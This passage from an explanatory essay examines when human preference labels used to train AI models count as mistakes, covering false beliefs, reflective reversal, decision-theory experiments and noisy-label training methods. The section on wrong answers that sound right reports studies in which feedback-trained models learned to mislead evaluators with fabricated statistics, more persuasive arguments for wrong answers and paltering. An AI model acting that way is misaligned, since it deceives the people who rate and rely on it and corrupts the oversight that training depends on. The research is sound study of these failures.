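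Asking annotators for their reasons would help to separate these cases. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators gave a reason for each preference, choosing from more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful and other. If someone picks the false answer about the pans and ticks "more accurate", we can say the judgment is mistaken, but if they tick "more concise", the false claim may not have affected their choice. A reason given before any swap or correction is better than none, though Wu's swapped choices suggest we shouldn't trust such reasons too far.

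### Wrong answers that sound right

If raters got facts wrong at random, their errors would partly cancel out. A more worrying possibility is that some responses are especially good at producing false beliefs, because training on approval would then reward those responses.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on earlier evaluators' judgments and once with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed their two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests.

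The researchers then hired 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes per program. Those checking answers could read the passage, and those checking programs could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

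| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier evaluators' judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people became much worse at spotting their errors. After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabrications were more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

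These evaluators were straightforwardly mistaken, because they were judging correctness rather than choosing the response they liked. A rater who wants a true answer could believe the same fabrications when comparing two responses, and her label would then rest on a false belief. Ben's label wouldn't, because he isn't looking for a true answer.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage. The language model saw so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could only learn to sound right. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design.

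Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. In the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas before it had fallen while reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation.

Their result undermines the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. But the evaluators, who were trying to be accurate and were paid for accuracy, still accepted many more wrong answers once the answers came with better arguments, even if the models had learned to argue under unusual conditions.

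*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). For example, a car dealer palters if he tells you that a car had one careful owner but not that it was flooded. A rater can therefore form a false belief even if every sentence she read was true.

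### What voters chose

There is limited but suggestive evidence that people choose false answers in real conversations. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) fact-checked a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error.

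In two cases, a user picked the response with the most errors. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the counts don't show whether those users had noticed the errors. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors, so they would have been easy to miss.

The sample also included a real user who resembled Carla. This user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the factually correct replies propaganda. More of the same evidence might not change this user's vote, but the vote could still depend on beliefs about vaccines. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

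PRISM also gives a rough idea of how many people resemble Ana. Participants described in their own words how an AI model should behave, and 49% asked for truthfulness. Nobody had prompted them to mention it, so the share who care about truth is probably higher. But they meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted all sides of the question, and a few wanted truths they thought others were suppressing. People like these might disagree about whether a supposed correction is accurate.

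A larger dataset shows how a voter might come to trust a response too much. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web and cite what they find. They added features of the responses, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley–Terry model and found that responses with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209).

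For a smaller set of English conversations, the researchers had an AI model check whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In both cases, if two responses are otherwise even, a one-unit lead on the researchers' normalized scale raises the chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though they would probably count against a response if voters were reading them.

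The obvious explanation is that people see the links, assume they support the text, and don't click. In that case, many of these votes rest on a false belief. But people might also like links for further reading, and responses with more citations may be better in ways the analysis didn't measure. The researchers used existing votes, so they couldn't tell voters that the links were irrelevant and ask them to vote again.

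### Arena's factuality audit

In 2026, Arena began to measure truth without asking why people had voted as they did. Its factuality audit produces an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checks, in five steps:

1. Arena takes a random sample of battles, its name for comparisons between two models' responses.
2. It extracts the individual claims from each response and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. The US president's age would count, but a claim that the president is doing a good job wouldn't.
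3. AI search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims that it has already verified, so that claims with an estimate of 80% should turn out to be true about 80% of the time.
4. It averages the probabilities for each response and converts the gap between the two averages into a result from 0 to 1. A small gap counts as close to a draw, and a large one as a clear win for the more truthful response.
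5. It fits a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and the factual results together, giving the factual results a weight of 25% by default.

A response that makes no checkable claims ties on truth with one whose claims are true overall, and beats one whose claims are false overall. If neither response makes checkable claims, only the vote counts. A model therefore can't win on truth by making its responses longer, and one that keeps refusing to answer will still lose votes.

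Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way, from about 170,000 battles. About 87% of the claims in ordinary conversations were true, as were 89% of the claims from models with web search. Models with higher scores from voters tended to be only slightly more factual. That doesn't show the voters were fooled, because a refusal can be factual and still deserve to lose.

Suppose the audit had sampled the vote about the cake pans. The search agents might give a 2% chance that the pans are the same size and a 98% chance that they differ, so the correct answer would easily win the factual comparison. Arena would still keep the vote unchanged and count it for the confident answer, as a record of what somebody preferred, while the factual result would count for the correct answer.

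This seems a sensible way to handle a voter whose motives nobody knows. Surge AI complained that voters reward false answers, and the audit lowers the scores of models that give such answers. It can't distinguish Ana from Ben or Carla, but lowering those scores doesn't require showing that any particular voter made a mistake.

Averaging can hide a serious false claim among true ones. Suppose the confident answer had also included nine true claims about baking, each with a 98% chance of being true. Its average would rise from 2% to about 88%, and the gap between the responses would shrink to a tenth of its size, even though the false claim would still ruin the cake. The audit also checks claims one at a time, so it would probably miss paltering.

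### Beliefs about the model being trained

A rater can know everything about both responses and still choose one because of a false belief about the system that will learn from her label. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. One clip shows the car taking a short road along the edge of a cliff, and the other shows it taking a longer road well away from the edge. The cliff road is faster, so a rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer that clip. But if the trained car will only imitate the clip roughly, it may go over the edge, and she would do better to choose the longer road.

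They modify the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(S_A − S_B)))

Here S_A is the total value of the car's actions in clip A, given how the rater expects the car to drive in future, and α sets how reliably she picks the clip with the higher total. Suppose the risky road is worth 1 if the car succeeds and −1 if it fails, while the safe road is worth 0. A rater who expects success 80% of the time values the risky road at 0.6 and prefers it. If the car will succeed only 30% of the time, the true value is −0.4, and she has labeled the wrong road as better.

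To see whether people think this way, the researchers divided participants into three groups. One group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks and evened out the groups.

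People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Seeing a crash might also make people more anxious about driving in general, as well as lower their opinion of this car, so the study doesn't fully isolate the effect of their beliefs.

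The test for Ana also works here: we ask whether the rater would still prefer the cliff road if she knew how clumsy the car would be. If not, her judgment about the car is mistaken, although she may have seen everything in both clips correctly. Similarly, a rater of text might prefer a response that states a drug dose outright to one that also suggests asking a pharmacist, because both give the right dose and she wrongly assumes that the model always will.

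Raters shouldn't necessarily assume that the agent will act badly. In a simulation where an agent that sometimes moved at random had to walk past a cliff, labels based on the correct rate of random moves usually produced the best results. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on a perfect agent produced an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for labels based on the correct rate.

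The right belief is also hard to form, because it concerns how well the agent will perform after training on labels that raters haven't finished giving. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limitations, or training it in stages and showing them the latest version between batches. Seeing a recent version miss a corner, for example, would give a rater some idea of the agent's ability.

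## Is a label mistaken if the rater would reverse it on reflection?

A rater can know everything relevant about two responses and still come to regret her label. Suppose Ana asks for feedback on a short story she has written. One response praises the story warmly, and the other argues that the opening gives away the ending. She marks the praise as better. Then a friend asks what she wanted the feedback for. Ana says she was hoping to improve the story before sending it to a magazine, rereads the responses, and decides she should have marked the criticism as better.

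Her friend told her nothing new about either response, so she wasn't correcting a false belief about them. Her label wasn't a slip either, because she did like the praise more when she voted. If it was a mistake, it was one by the standard of her reflective judgment, under which a label is mistaken if the rater would disown it after thinking it over. The answer can differ between raters. If Ben voted the same way, heard the same question, and said he only wanted cheering up, his label would not be mistaken by that standard.

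### Savage changes an answer

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician with a theory of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. In the version that Savage later printed, somebody draws one of 100 tickets, and each gamble pays as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
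| 1A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage chose 1A over 1B, as many people do, because 1A guarantees half a million dollars. He also chose 2B over 2A, because 2B has by far the larger prize and nearly the same chance of winning (10% versus 11%).

These choices conflict with Savage's own theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same amount whichever gamble you pick from a pair, so they shouldn't influence your choice. If you cover the last column of the table, the two pairs become identical, so anyone who prefers 1A should also prefer 2A. After looking at the problem this way, Savage kept 1A and switched from 2B to 2A. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with his comment that "I have corrected an error". Savage granted that preferences are subjective and can't be wrong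 in one important sense, but he thought they can be wrong in a subtler sense.

Allais didn't think the original answers needed correcting. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais meant the problem as an argument about how "the rational man" chooses, so Allais took those answers as evidence against expected utility theory.

In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa (2010) proposes a test that fits Savage's experience. A person's behavior is rational for her if she doesn't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it that contains no new facts. A gambler was irrational if a theoretical argument makes him regret his bet, but not necessarily if he regrets it because it lost. Ana's vote for the praise fails this test and Ben's passes. The person herself decides the result, and no expert can overturn it.

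Gilboa admits that the test has a strange consequence. Suppose two people answer Allais's problem as Savage first did, and a decision theorist explains the principle to them. One understands it and wants to change her answer. The other doesn't understand it and keeps his. By Gilboa's definition, the first person was irrational and the second was rational. Similarly, a rater who can't follow a criticism of her label will stand by it, so the test won't count the label as mistaken.

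Gilboa accepts this because he means the test to show what explanation can achieve. Teaching people the theory makes sense if they want to change their choices once they understand it. Otherwise, they will go on choosing as before. A developer could reason similarly about labels. Raters who reject their labels on reflection might have given better ones with more time or a reminder to think about what they wanted, but extra time won't change the labels that raters stand by.

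### Annotators who rejected their own reasons

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used reflection to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Their annotators read a short text and a statement, and marked whether the text makes the statement true, makes it false, or leaves it open.

Four annotators labeled the same 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and marked whether each one made sense for its label. In this study, a label counts as an error if nobody who gave it upheld their own reason for it.

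According to the text in one item, a newspaper's price for preprints (ready-printed advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The item's statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Annotator | Reason, in short | Upheld by its author? | Upheld by the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | It's $5 for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 of 3 |
| Left open | 1 | The text says only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 of 3 |
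| Left open | 3 | The text doesn't give a maximum | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| False | 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

Nobody upheld the reason for "true", so that label is an error by anyone's standard. Annotator 2, who wrote the reason for "false", no longer thought it made sense, so that label also counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators thought the reason did make sense.

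Overall, the annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, while at least two of the other three annotators upheld 82.8%. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels were errors by the researchers' definition, or about 15%. (The paper also gives a figure of 188 items with errors that annotators identified themselves. That presumably counts every item with at least one disowned reason, since 129 mistaken labels can't occupy 188 items.)

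The method would need some changes before it could find mistaken preference labels. Under the researchers' definition, a label isn't an error for anyone who gave it if at least one of them stands by a reason for it. That suits a question about a text, because if "false" is a defensible reading, it doesn't matter who defends it. But if Ana disowns her vote for the praise and Ben stands by his, his reason doesn't make her label correct.

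Her peers' opinions also count for less. Anyone can check that the newspaper text doesn't give a maximum price, but Ana knows better than her peers do which response she likes.

Ana may also want something different by the time she reconsiders her label. A month later, she may have sent off her story and want only praise, so a researcher should ask her whether her reason was a good one given what she wanted when she chose the label.

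The anonymous list is worth copying, since Wu's swapped choices suggest that people will defend whatever they think they chose. But the annotators read their colleagues' reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds because of a colleague's argument rather than because they had caught their own mistake.

### Change the choice or drop the principle?

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people who, unlike Savage, had no theory to protect would also revise their choices to fit a principle. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they would like choices to be made for them according to each of six principles. One principle was that if you would choose soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie, you should still choose soup when the pie has run out. The participants then chose between gambles for real money, and the researchers picked gambles on which people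 often break the principles. Whenever participants had broken a principle they had adopted, the software showed them the principle and their choices side by side. They could change their choices, drop the principle, do both, or do neither.

About 85% of participants adopted each principle, but they broke it roughly as often as people who hadn't adopted it. In the 468 resulting conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the principle 47% of the time, dropped the principle 13% of the time, and left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of these violations were mistaken choices, but they don't claim that violations are mistakes in general.

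Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and found nearly the opposite among 237 students in Bonn. They counted a violation as a mistake if the student later endorsed the principle and brought her choices into line with it, and as intentional if she rejected the principle and kept breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these definitions were intentional.

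People can have a good reason to break a principle. In one of the Bonn problems, both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has better odds overall because it offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. However, whenever the second gamble pays €30, the first pays nothing, so anyone who takes the first may regret missing the €30. A person who hates that feeling might sensibly accept slightly worse odds to avoid it.

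Herweg and colleagues changed several parts of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design at once. Nielsen and Rehbeck had mixed the six principles with their absurd opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", which may have made the sensible ones look more attractive. Herweg and colleagues left the absurd ones out, and on average only 61% of participants adopted a principle. They also called the principles "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", displayed the gambles to show which outcomes went together, and let participants review all their choices under a principle at once, including those that didn't conflict with it.

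The display format changed how often people broke some principles. When another 112 students saw the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, nobody chose the gamble with the worse odds. But for the other principles, intentional violations still far outnumbered mistakes.

It mattered much more whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered a review only to people who adopted a principle and then broke it, while Herweg and colleagues included everyone. When they reanalyzed their data without the people who had initially declined a principle, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points:

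| Principle | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, initial adopters only |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the gamble with the better odds | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Treat gambles with the same odds alike | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Ignore an outcome that both gambles share | 90.6% | 62.5% |

This makes sense, because someone who never accepted a principle is unlikely to regret breaking it. If we want to know whether people who accept a principle see their violations as errors, we should look only at those people. But a developer who wants to know how many labels their raters would disown has to include the raters who reject the principle. (The last principle in the table is close to the one that persuaded Savage, and the students in Bonn rejected it most often.)

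Even among the initial adopters, mistakes significantly outnumbered intentional violations only for the principle about better odds. The rest of the gap between the two experiments could come from the absurd principles, the wording or the joint review. Herweg and colleagues didn't test these separately.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and repeated the part about the soup principle with 451 people. They found that people wanted to follow all six principles but saw violations as mistakes for only two, the soup principle and the one about A, B and C. They suggest that the other four are harder to grasp, so people may not recognize a violation even when someone shows it to them. If so, some of the "intentional" violations in Bonn may have come from people who hadn't understood the principle they violated.

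Herweg and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Humphrey and Kruse in which 147 people read arguments against what they had just chosen. Those who had broken Savage's principle read a case for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Afterwards, 32 people switched to following the principle and 33 switched to breaking it, so reflection changed many answers but didn't favor the principle overall.

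### When a stated priority and a rating disagree

Raters' principles are usually much vaguer than these. Before rating any responses, the participants in PRISM said how important it was to them that an AI model's responses be factual, creative, safe and so on. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants gave to 29,347 responses. They calculated a score for each of seven qualities from the text of each response. People who said a quality mattered more to them didn't give higher ratings to responses that scored higher on it. Features that the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as closely related to the ratings.

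It is tempting to conclude that people's ratings betray their priorities, and that the ratings should yield, as Savage's choice of 2B did. But the researchers also tried a measure based on how other participants perceived each model. People who cared more about a quality did favor responses from models that others saw as strong on it. So part of the mismatch may come from the text scores, since a program that scans a response for signs of creativity can easily miss what a reader finds creative. (The second measure has its own weakness. It describes a model's general reputation instead of the particular response, and a model with a reputation for creativity may just be good all round.)

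It is hard to show that a label conflicts with a rater's general priority. Suppose Carla says that she cares most about informative answers, and then marks the longer of two responses as better. She may have found the longer one more informative, so she has contradicted herself only if she agrees that the shorter one told her more and can't point to anything else that mattered to her.

Specific requests are more useful than general priorities, which didn't predict how much weight participants gave to length. Participants who wrote in their feedback that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. If Carla has asked for short answers and then marks a long one as better, the conflict is at least clear enough to be worth showing to her.

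When a rater's label conflicts with a principle she holds, either one may need to change. The philosopher John Rawls thought that we should adjust our principles and our judgments about particular cases to each other until they fit, and this seems right for raters too. Suppose Carla says that shorter answers are always better, but she prefers a long answer to a short one. If she chose the long answer because she was tired and it looked thorough, she will probably want to change the label. But if she had asked for a bread recipe, and only the long answer gave an oven temperature, she should keep the label and give up the principle.

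Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants seem to have judged principles this way. When they broke one of the absurd principles they had adopted, they dropped the principle 35% of the time and changed their choices 20% of the time. When they broke one of the sensible principles, they changed their choices more often than they dropped the principle.

### Asking a better-informed self

Some philosophers use idealized reflection to define what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew all about his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. Railton proposes that a person's good depends on what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want in his actual situation.

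In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed students inconsistencies in their hypothetical retirement investment choices and let them choose again. They assume that the reconsidered choices are closer to what the students would prefer after full deliberation and without errors in thinking.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information might change a person so much that the informed version would no longer speak for the original. Suppose Ana spends the winter studying poetry and now finds the second goldfish poem trite. Her taste has changed, but that doesn't show she was mistaken about the poem she liked in the autumn. Even a little reflection can create a preference. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to match the principle. That participant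 may have had no preference beforehand and used the principle to break a tie.

Railton's theory provides part of a reply, because its test is what the informed person would want for their uninformed self. A wine expert can recommend a cheap, sweet bottle to a friend who will enjoy it. Similarly, the well-read Ana can say that the second poem was the right choice for the reader she used to be. Another reply is to require much less than full information. Thinking for ten minutes about why she wanted feedback on her story changes Ana's verdict without turning her into somebody else.

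But a little reflection isn't guaranteed to bring her closer to the verdict she would reach after a lot of it, as Benjamin and colleagues concede about their own procedure. (Halfway through a detective novel, a reader may be more confidently wrong about the murderer than on page one.)

The result of reflection may also depend on the order in which people consider things. In 1994, David Sobel questioned whether anyone could become fully informed about all the lives open to her. She would need to know what each life was like from the inside, and experiencing one could affect how she responded to the next. Comparing two eulogies is a much smaller task, but it can raise the same difficulty. If Ana first hears that the mourners badly need to laugh, the solemn draft may seem cold to her. If she first hears that the widow is very devout, the funny draft may seem crass, and the point about laughter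 may come too late to change her mind. In that case, there is no single judgment she would reach on reflection.

A researcher can check whether the order of the arguments explains a reversal by varying that order, ideally with the same person on different days. If Ana reverses her label whichever argument she hears first, the order can't be the explanation. If her verdict depends on the order, her reflective judgment doesn't settle whether the label was mistaken, though the standard can still decide other cases. Benjamin and colleagues had students reconsider their choices repeatedly and found no sign that the students switched back and forth within a session.

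Tiredness can also keep a rater from reversing a label. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where participants tended to have more conflicts to review, they left 33% of the conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A rater who stands by the final label of a long session may do so only because they want to finish.

If Ana changes her label after hearing an argument, she may have seen a good reason, or she may have given in to someone who sounded sure. A follow-up experiment that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran online with 500 people casts doubt on treating revision as a sign of insight. It tested the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one you prefer, along with the absurd opposite of that principle. People who had adopted one of these principles and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time,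 whether it was the sensible principle or the absurd one.

People who scored lower on a test of careful thinking were also more inclined to favor the sensible principle over their own choices. When the two conflicted, they changed their choices 36% of the time and dropped the principle 17% of the time, while people who scored higher were about equally likely to do either. Perhaps the higher scorers had better reasons for their original choices, or perhaps the lower scorers were quicker to defer to a rule they were shown.

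Researchers can reduce this pressure, though probably not remove it. Benjamin and colleagues often invited students to reconsider choices that were already consistent. The students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of their consistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers just because someone had asked again. They may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency, which Benjamin and colleagues call the central limitation of experiments like theirs. With labels, a researcher could give Ana the best case for each response, make it easy to keep her original answer, and ask her again a week later without arguing for either response.

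Persuasion isn't always suspect either, since an argument persuaded Savage. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) defend Savage's reasoning, but deny that it supports behavioral scientists who claim to identify errors in other people's preferences. Savage reasoned from a preference for 1A that he was sure of and a principle he accepted. The friend's question about the short story was similar because it appealed to Ana's own aim of improving the story. If the friend had insisted that serious writers don't need praise, and Ana had changed her label to avoid seeming vain, she would have reversed it without discovering any mistake.

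## Can the labels alone show which ones are mistakes?

Every check so far has needed something besides the label, such as the rater's groan, a written reason or a tape measure. Developers often have only a file of several hundred thousand labels, each an A or a B, and want a program to find the mistaken ones.

### Eighty labels out of a hundred

Suppose 80 of every 100 labels favor response A over response B. Let p be the chance that a rater really prefers A, and let e be the chance that a slip flips her label. A label for A can come from someone who prefers A and doesn't slip, or from someone who prefers B and does. The expected share of labels for A is therefore

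(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

We know that this comes to 0.8, but that gives us one equation with two unknowns. Here are four of its many solutions, with the gap in Bradley–Terry scores that each true preference rate implies:

| Raters who prefer A (p) | Labels flipped (e) | Labels for A | True score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% | No limit |
| 90% | 12.5% | 80% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 1.4 |
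| 20% | 100% | 80% | −1.4 |

The 20 labels for B could all be slips, or they could all be accurate. If 90% of raters prefer A and one label in eight is a slip, about 11 of the 20 are slips and 9 are accurate, but nothing in the file shows which are which. The last row describes raters who mostly prefer B and press the wrong button every time, as would happen if the scale were reversed.

Asking the same people again narrows things down:

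| What the raters are like | Labels for A | Same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, nobody slips | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone's preference fluctuates, favoring A 80% of the time | 80% | 68% |
| Everyone always prefers A but slips 20% of the time | 80% | 68% |
| 90% always prefer A, 10% always prefer B, everyone slips 12.5% of the time | 80% | 78% |

The 68% comes from 0.8² + 0.2², the chance of two As plus the chance of two Bs. If everybody repeats their first answer, the raters probably just disagree with each other. If only 68% do, something varies within each rater. (That is also the rate at which people repeated their ChatGPT comparisons after three days.)

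Raters repeat their labels at the same rate whether their preferences fluctuate or they sometimes click the wrong option. In both cases, each label has an independent four-in-five chance of being A, so asking a hundred times wouldn't show which explanation is right.

We could ask the rater again after ten seconds. If we assume that a preference rarely changes that fast, a different answer probably means that one of the two was a slip. If she gives the same answer, she may just be repeating what she remembers. Our assumption about how fast preferences change doesn't come from the labels.

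### Fitting any values to any behavior

The AI researcher Paul Christiano posed an extreme version of this difficulty, which he called the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to work out, even approximately, what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of experiences.

Christiano thought that even this easy version was far from solved. A program that predicts Ana perfectly will reproduce her mistakes too. To serve her better than an imitation would, it needs a way to identify which parts of her behavior to leave out, and more accurate predictions don't provide one.

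Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a similar point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which assigns a number to how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and includes all her biases and blunders. They show that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce the behavior regardless.

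Suppose Ana always marks the funnier of two responses. She may like humor and choose what she likes. She may hate humor and reliably choose the response she likes less. Or she may not care about humor and choose the funnier response out of habit. All three explanations predict every label she will ever give. So does a fourth, that she values whatever she chooses, which would make every choice correct. Strict revealed-preference theorists hold roughly this view.

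Preferring the simplest account doesn't tell us whether a labeler "likes humor and chooses well" or "hates humor and chooses badly", because the two accounts are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both barely lengthens the program, because it takes only two minus signs.

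Some silly accounts may even be simpler than the true one. A realistic description of somebody's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. If we assume instead that she values whatever she does, we need none of that detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because they measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the language.

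*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But a developer wants to do more than predict Ana's labels. A developer who trains a joke-writing model for her needs to know whether she likes jokes.

We may still be able to know what Ana likes. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share some assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, and that observation alone can't supply these "normative assumptions".

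Even Ana's groan after a misclick is only more behavior. It is evidence of a slip if we assume that people who groan and say "I meant the other one" are usually telling the truth. That assumption is very safe, much safer than most of those developers need when they have only the labels.

### Assumptions that break the tie

If we assume that raters slip less than half the time, we can rule out the raters who always press the wrong button. If we also assume that slips are equally common on every pair, we can use one lopsided pair to limit how common they are. Suppose 98% of raters mark a real answer as better than a blank page. Then at most 2% of labels are slips, and on the original pair, between 80% and about 81% of raters must prefer A.

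But people probably slip less when one response is blank than when both are long essays. If so, the 2% limit doesn't carry over.

The Bradley–Terry model can also break the tie if we have a third response. Suppose 80% of labels favor A over B, and 80% favor B over C. Under the model, the odds multiply, so without slips, odds of 4 to 1 for each pair imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, and 94% of labels should favor A. If 12.5% of labels are slips, only 87% should favor A, and if 20% are slips, only 80% should. An engineer can therefore estimate the slip rate from the share of labels that favor A over C.

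Now suppose four-fifths of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, the other fifth rank them C, B, A, and nobody slips. The labels will favor A over B, B over C, and A over C, each by 80% to 20%. The engineer will conclude that one label in five is a slip, but those labels all accurately record what the minority prefers.

The engineer's arithmetic is fine. The trouble is that the Bradley–Terry model is a theory about how preferences fit together, and the engineer has counted every departure from it as a mistake. (Here, at least, repeating the questions would expose the problem, because everyone would give the same answers again.)

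### Training that expects flipped labels

Some training methods state explicitly how they assume labels go wrong. Two of them, cDPO and rDPO, are versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Both require the engineer to supply a flip rate, the probability that a label is reversed, and assume that it is the same for every label.

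*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly each label pulls on the model. In ordinary DPO, the pull is 1 − p, where p is now the probability the model currently gives the recorded label. cDPO subtracts e from this, while rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e).

Suppose an engineer applies these formulas to the pair with 80 labels for A and 20 for B, and assumes that 12.5% of labels are flips. For this pair alone, ordinary DPO gives an 80% chance that a rater prefers A. rDPO gives 90%, which correctly undoes the assumed flips. cDPO gives 72.5%, because it makes the model less confident instead. rDPO and cDPO move the estimate in opposite directions with the same assumed flip rate, and neither result shows whether that rate was right.

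Xu and colleagues object that a single flip rate is unrealistic, and propose a method that estimates a separate rate for each label. They assume that a rater's true intention follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that something external, such as a distraction or malicious tampering, may then flip the label. On this theory, a label for the less popular response may reflect the rater's true intention, which is an improvement on treating every such label as an error.

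One method estimates the chance that a label was flipped, using the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the model scores the responses. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training can treat the label as evidence for the response the rater rejected.

To test it, they planted flips in UltraFeedback, the dataset with the misrecorded scores of 10, using a program that relied on measurable features of the responses. When 40% of the training labels were flipped, a small model trained with their method agreed with 70.8% of the test labels, compared with 54.1% for the best competing method. Without planted flips, the lead was smaller, at 73.1% to 70.8%, and an AI judge did not prefer the model's responses to those from ordinary DPO.

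So the method is very good at finding planted flips that depend on features such as length. But real raters might also disagree more about long responses because there is more in them to like or dislike, and their labels would show a similar pattern. If Ben's unusual preference for short answers shows up mainly when the responses are long, the method could misclassify it as distraction.

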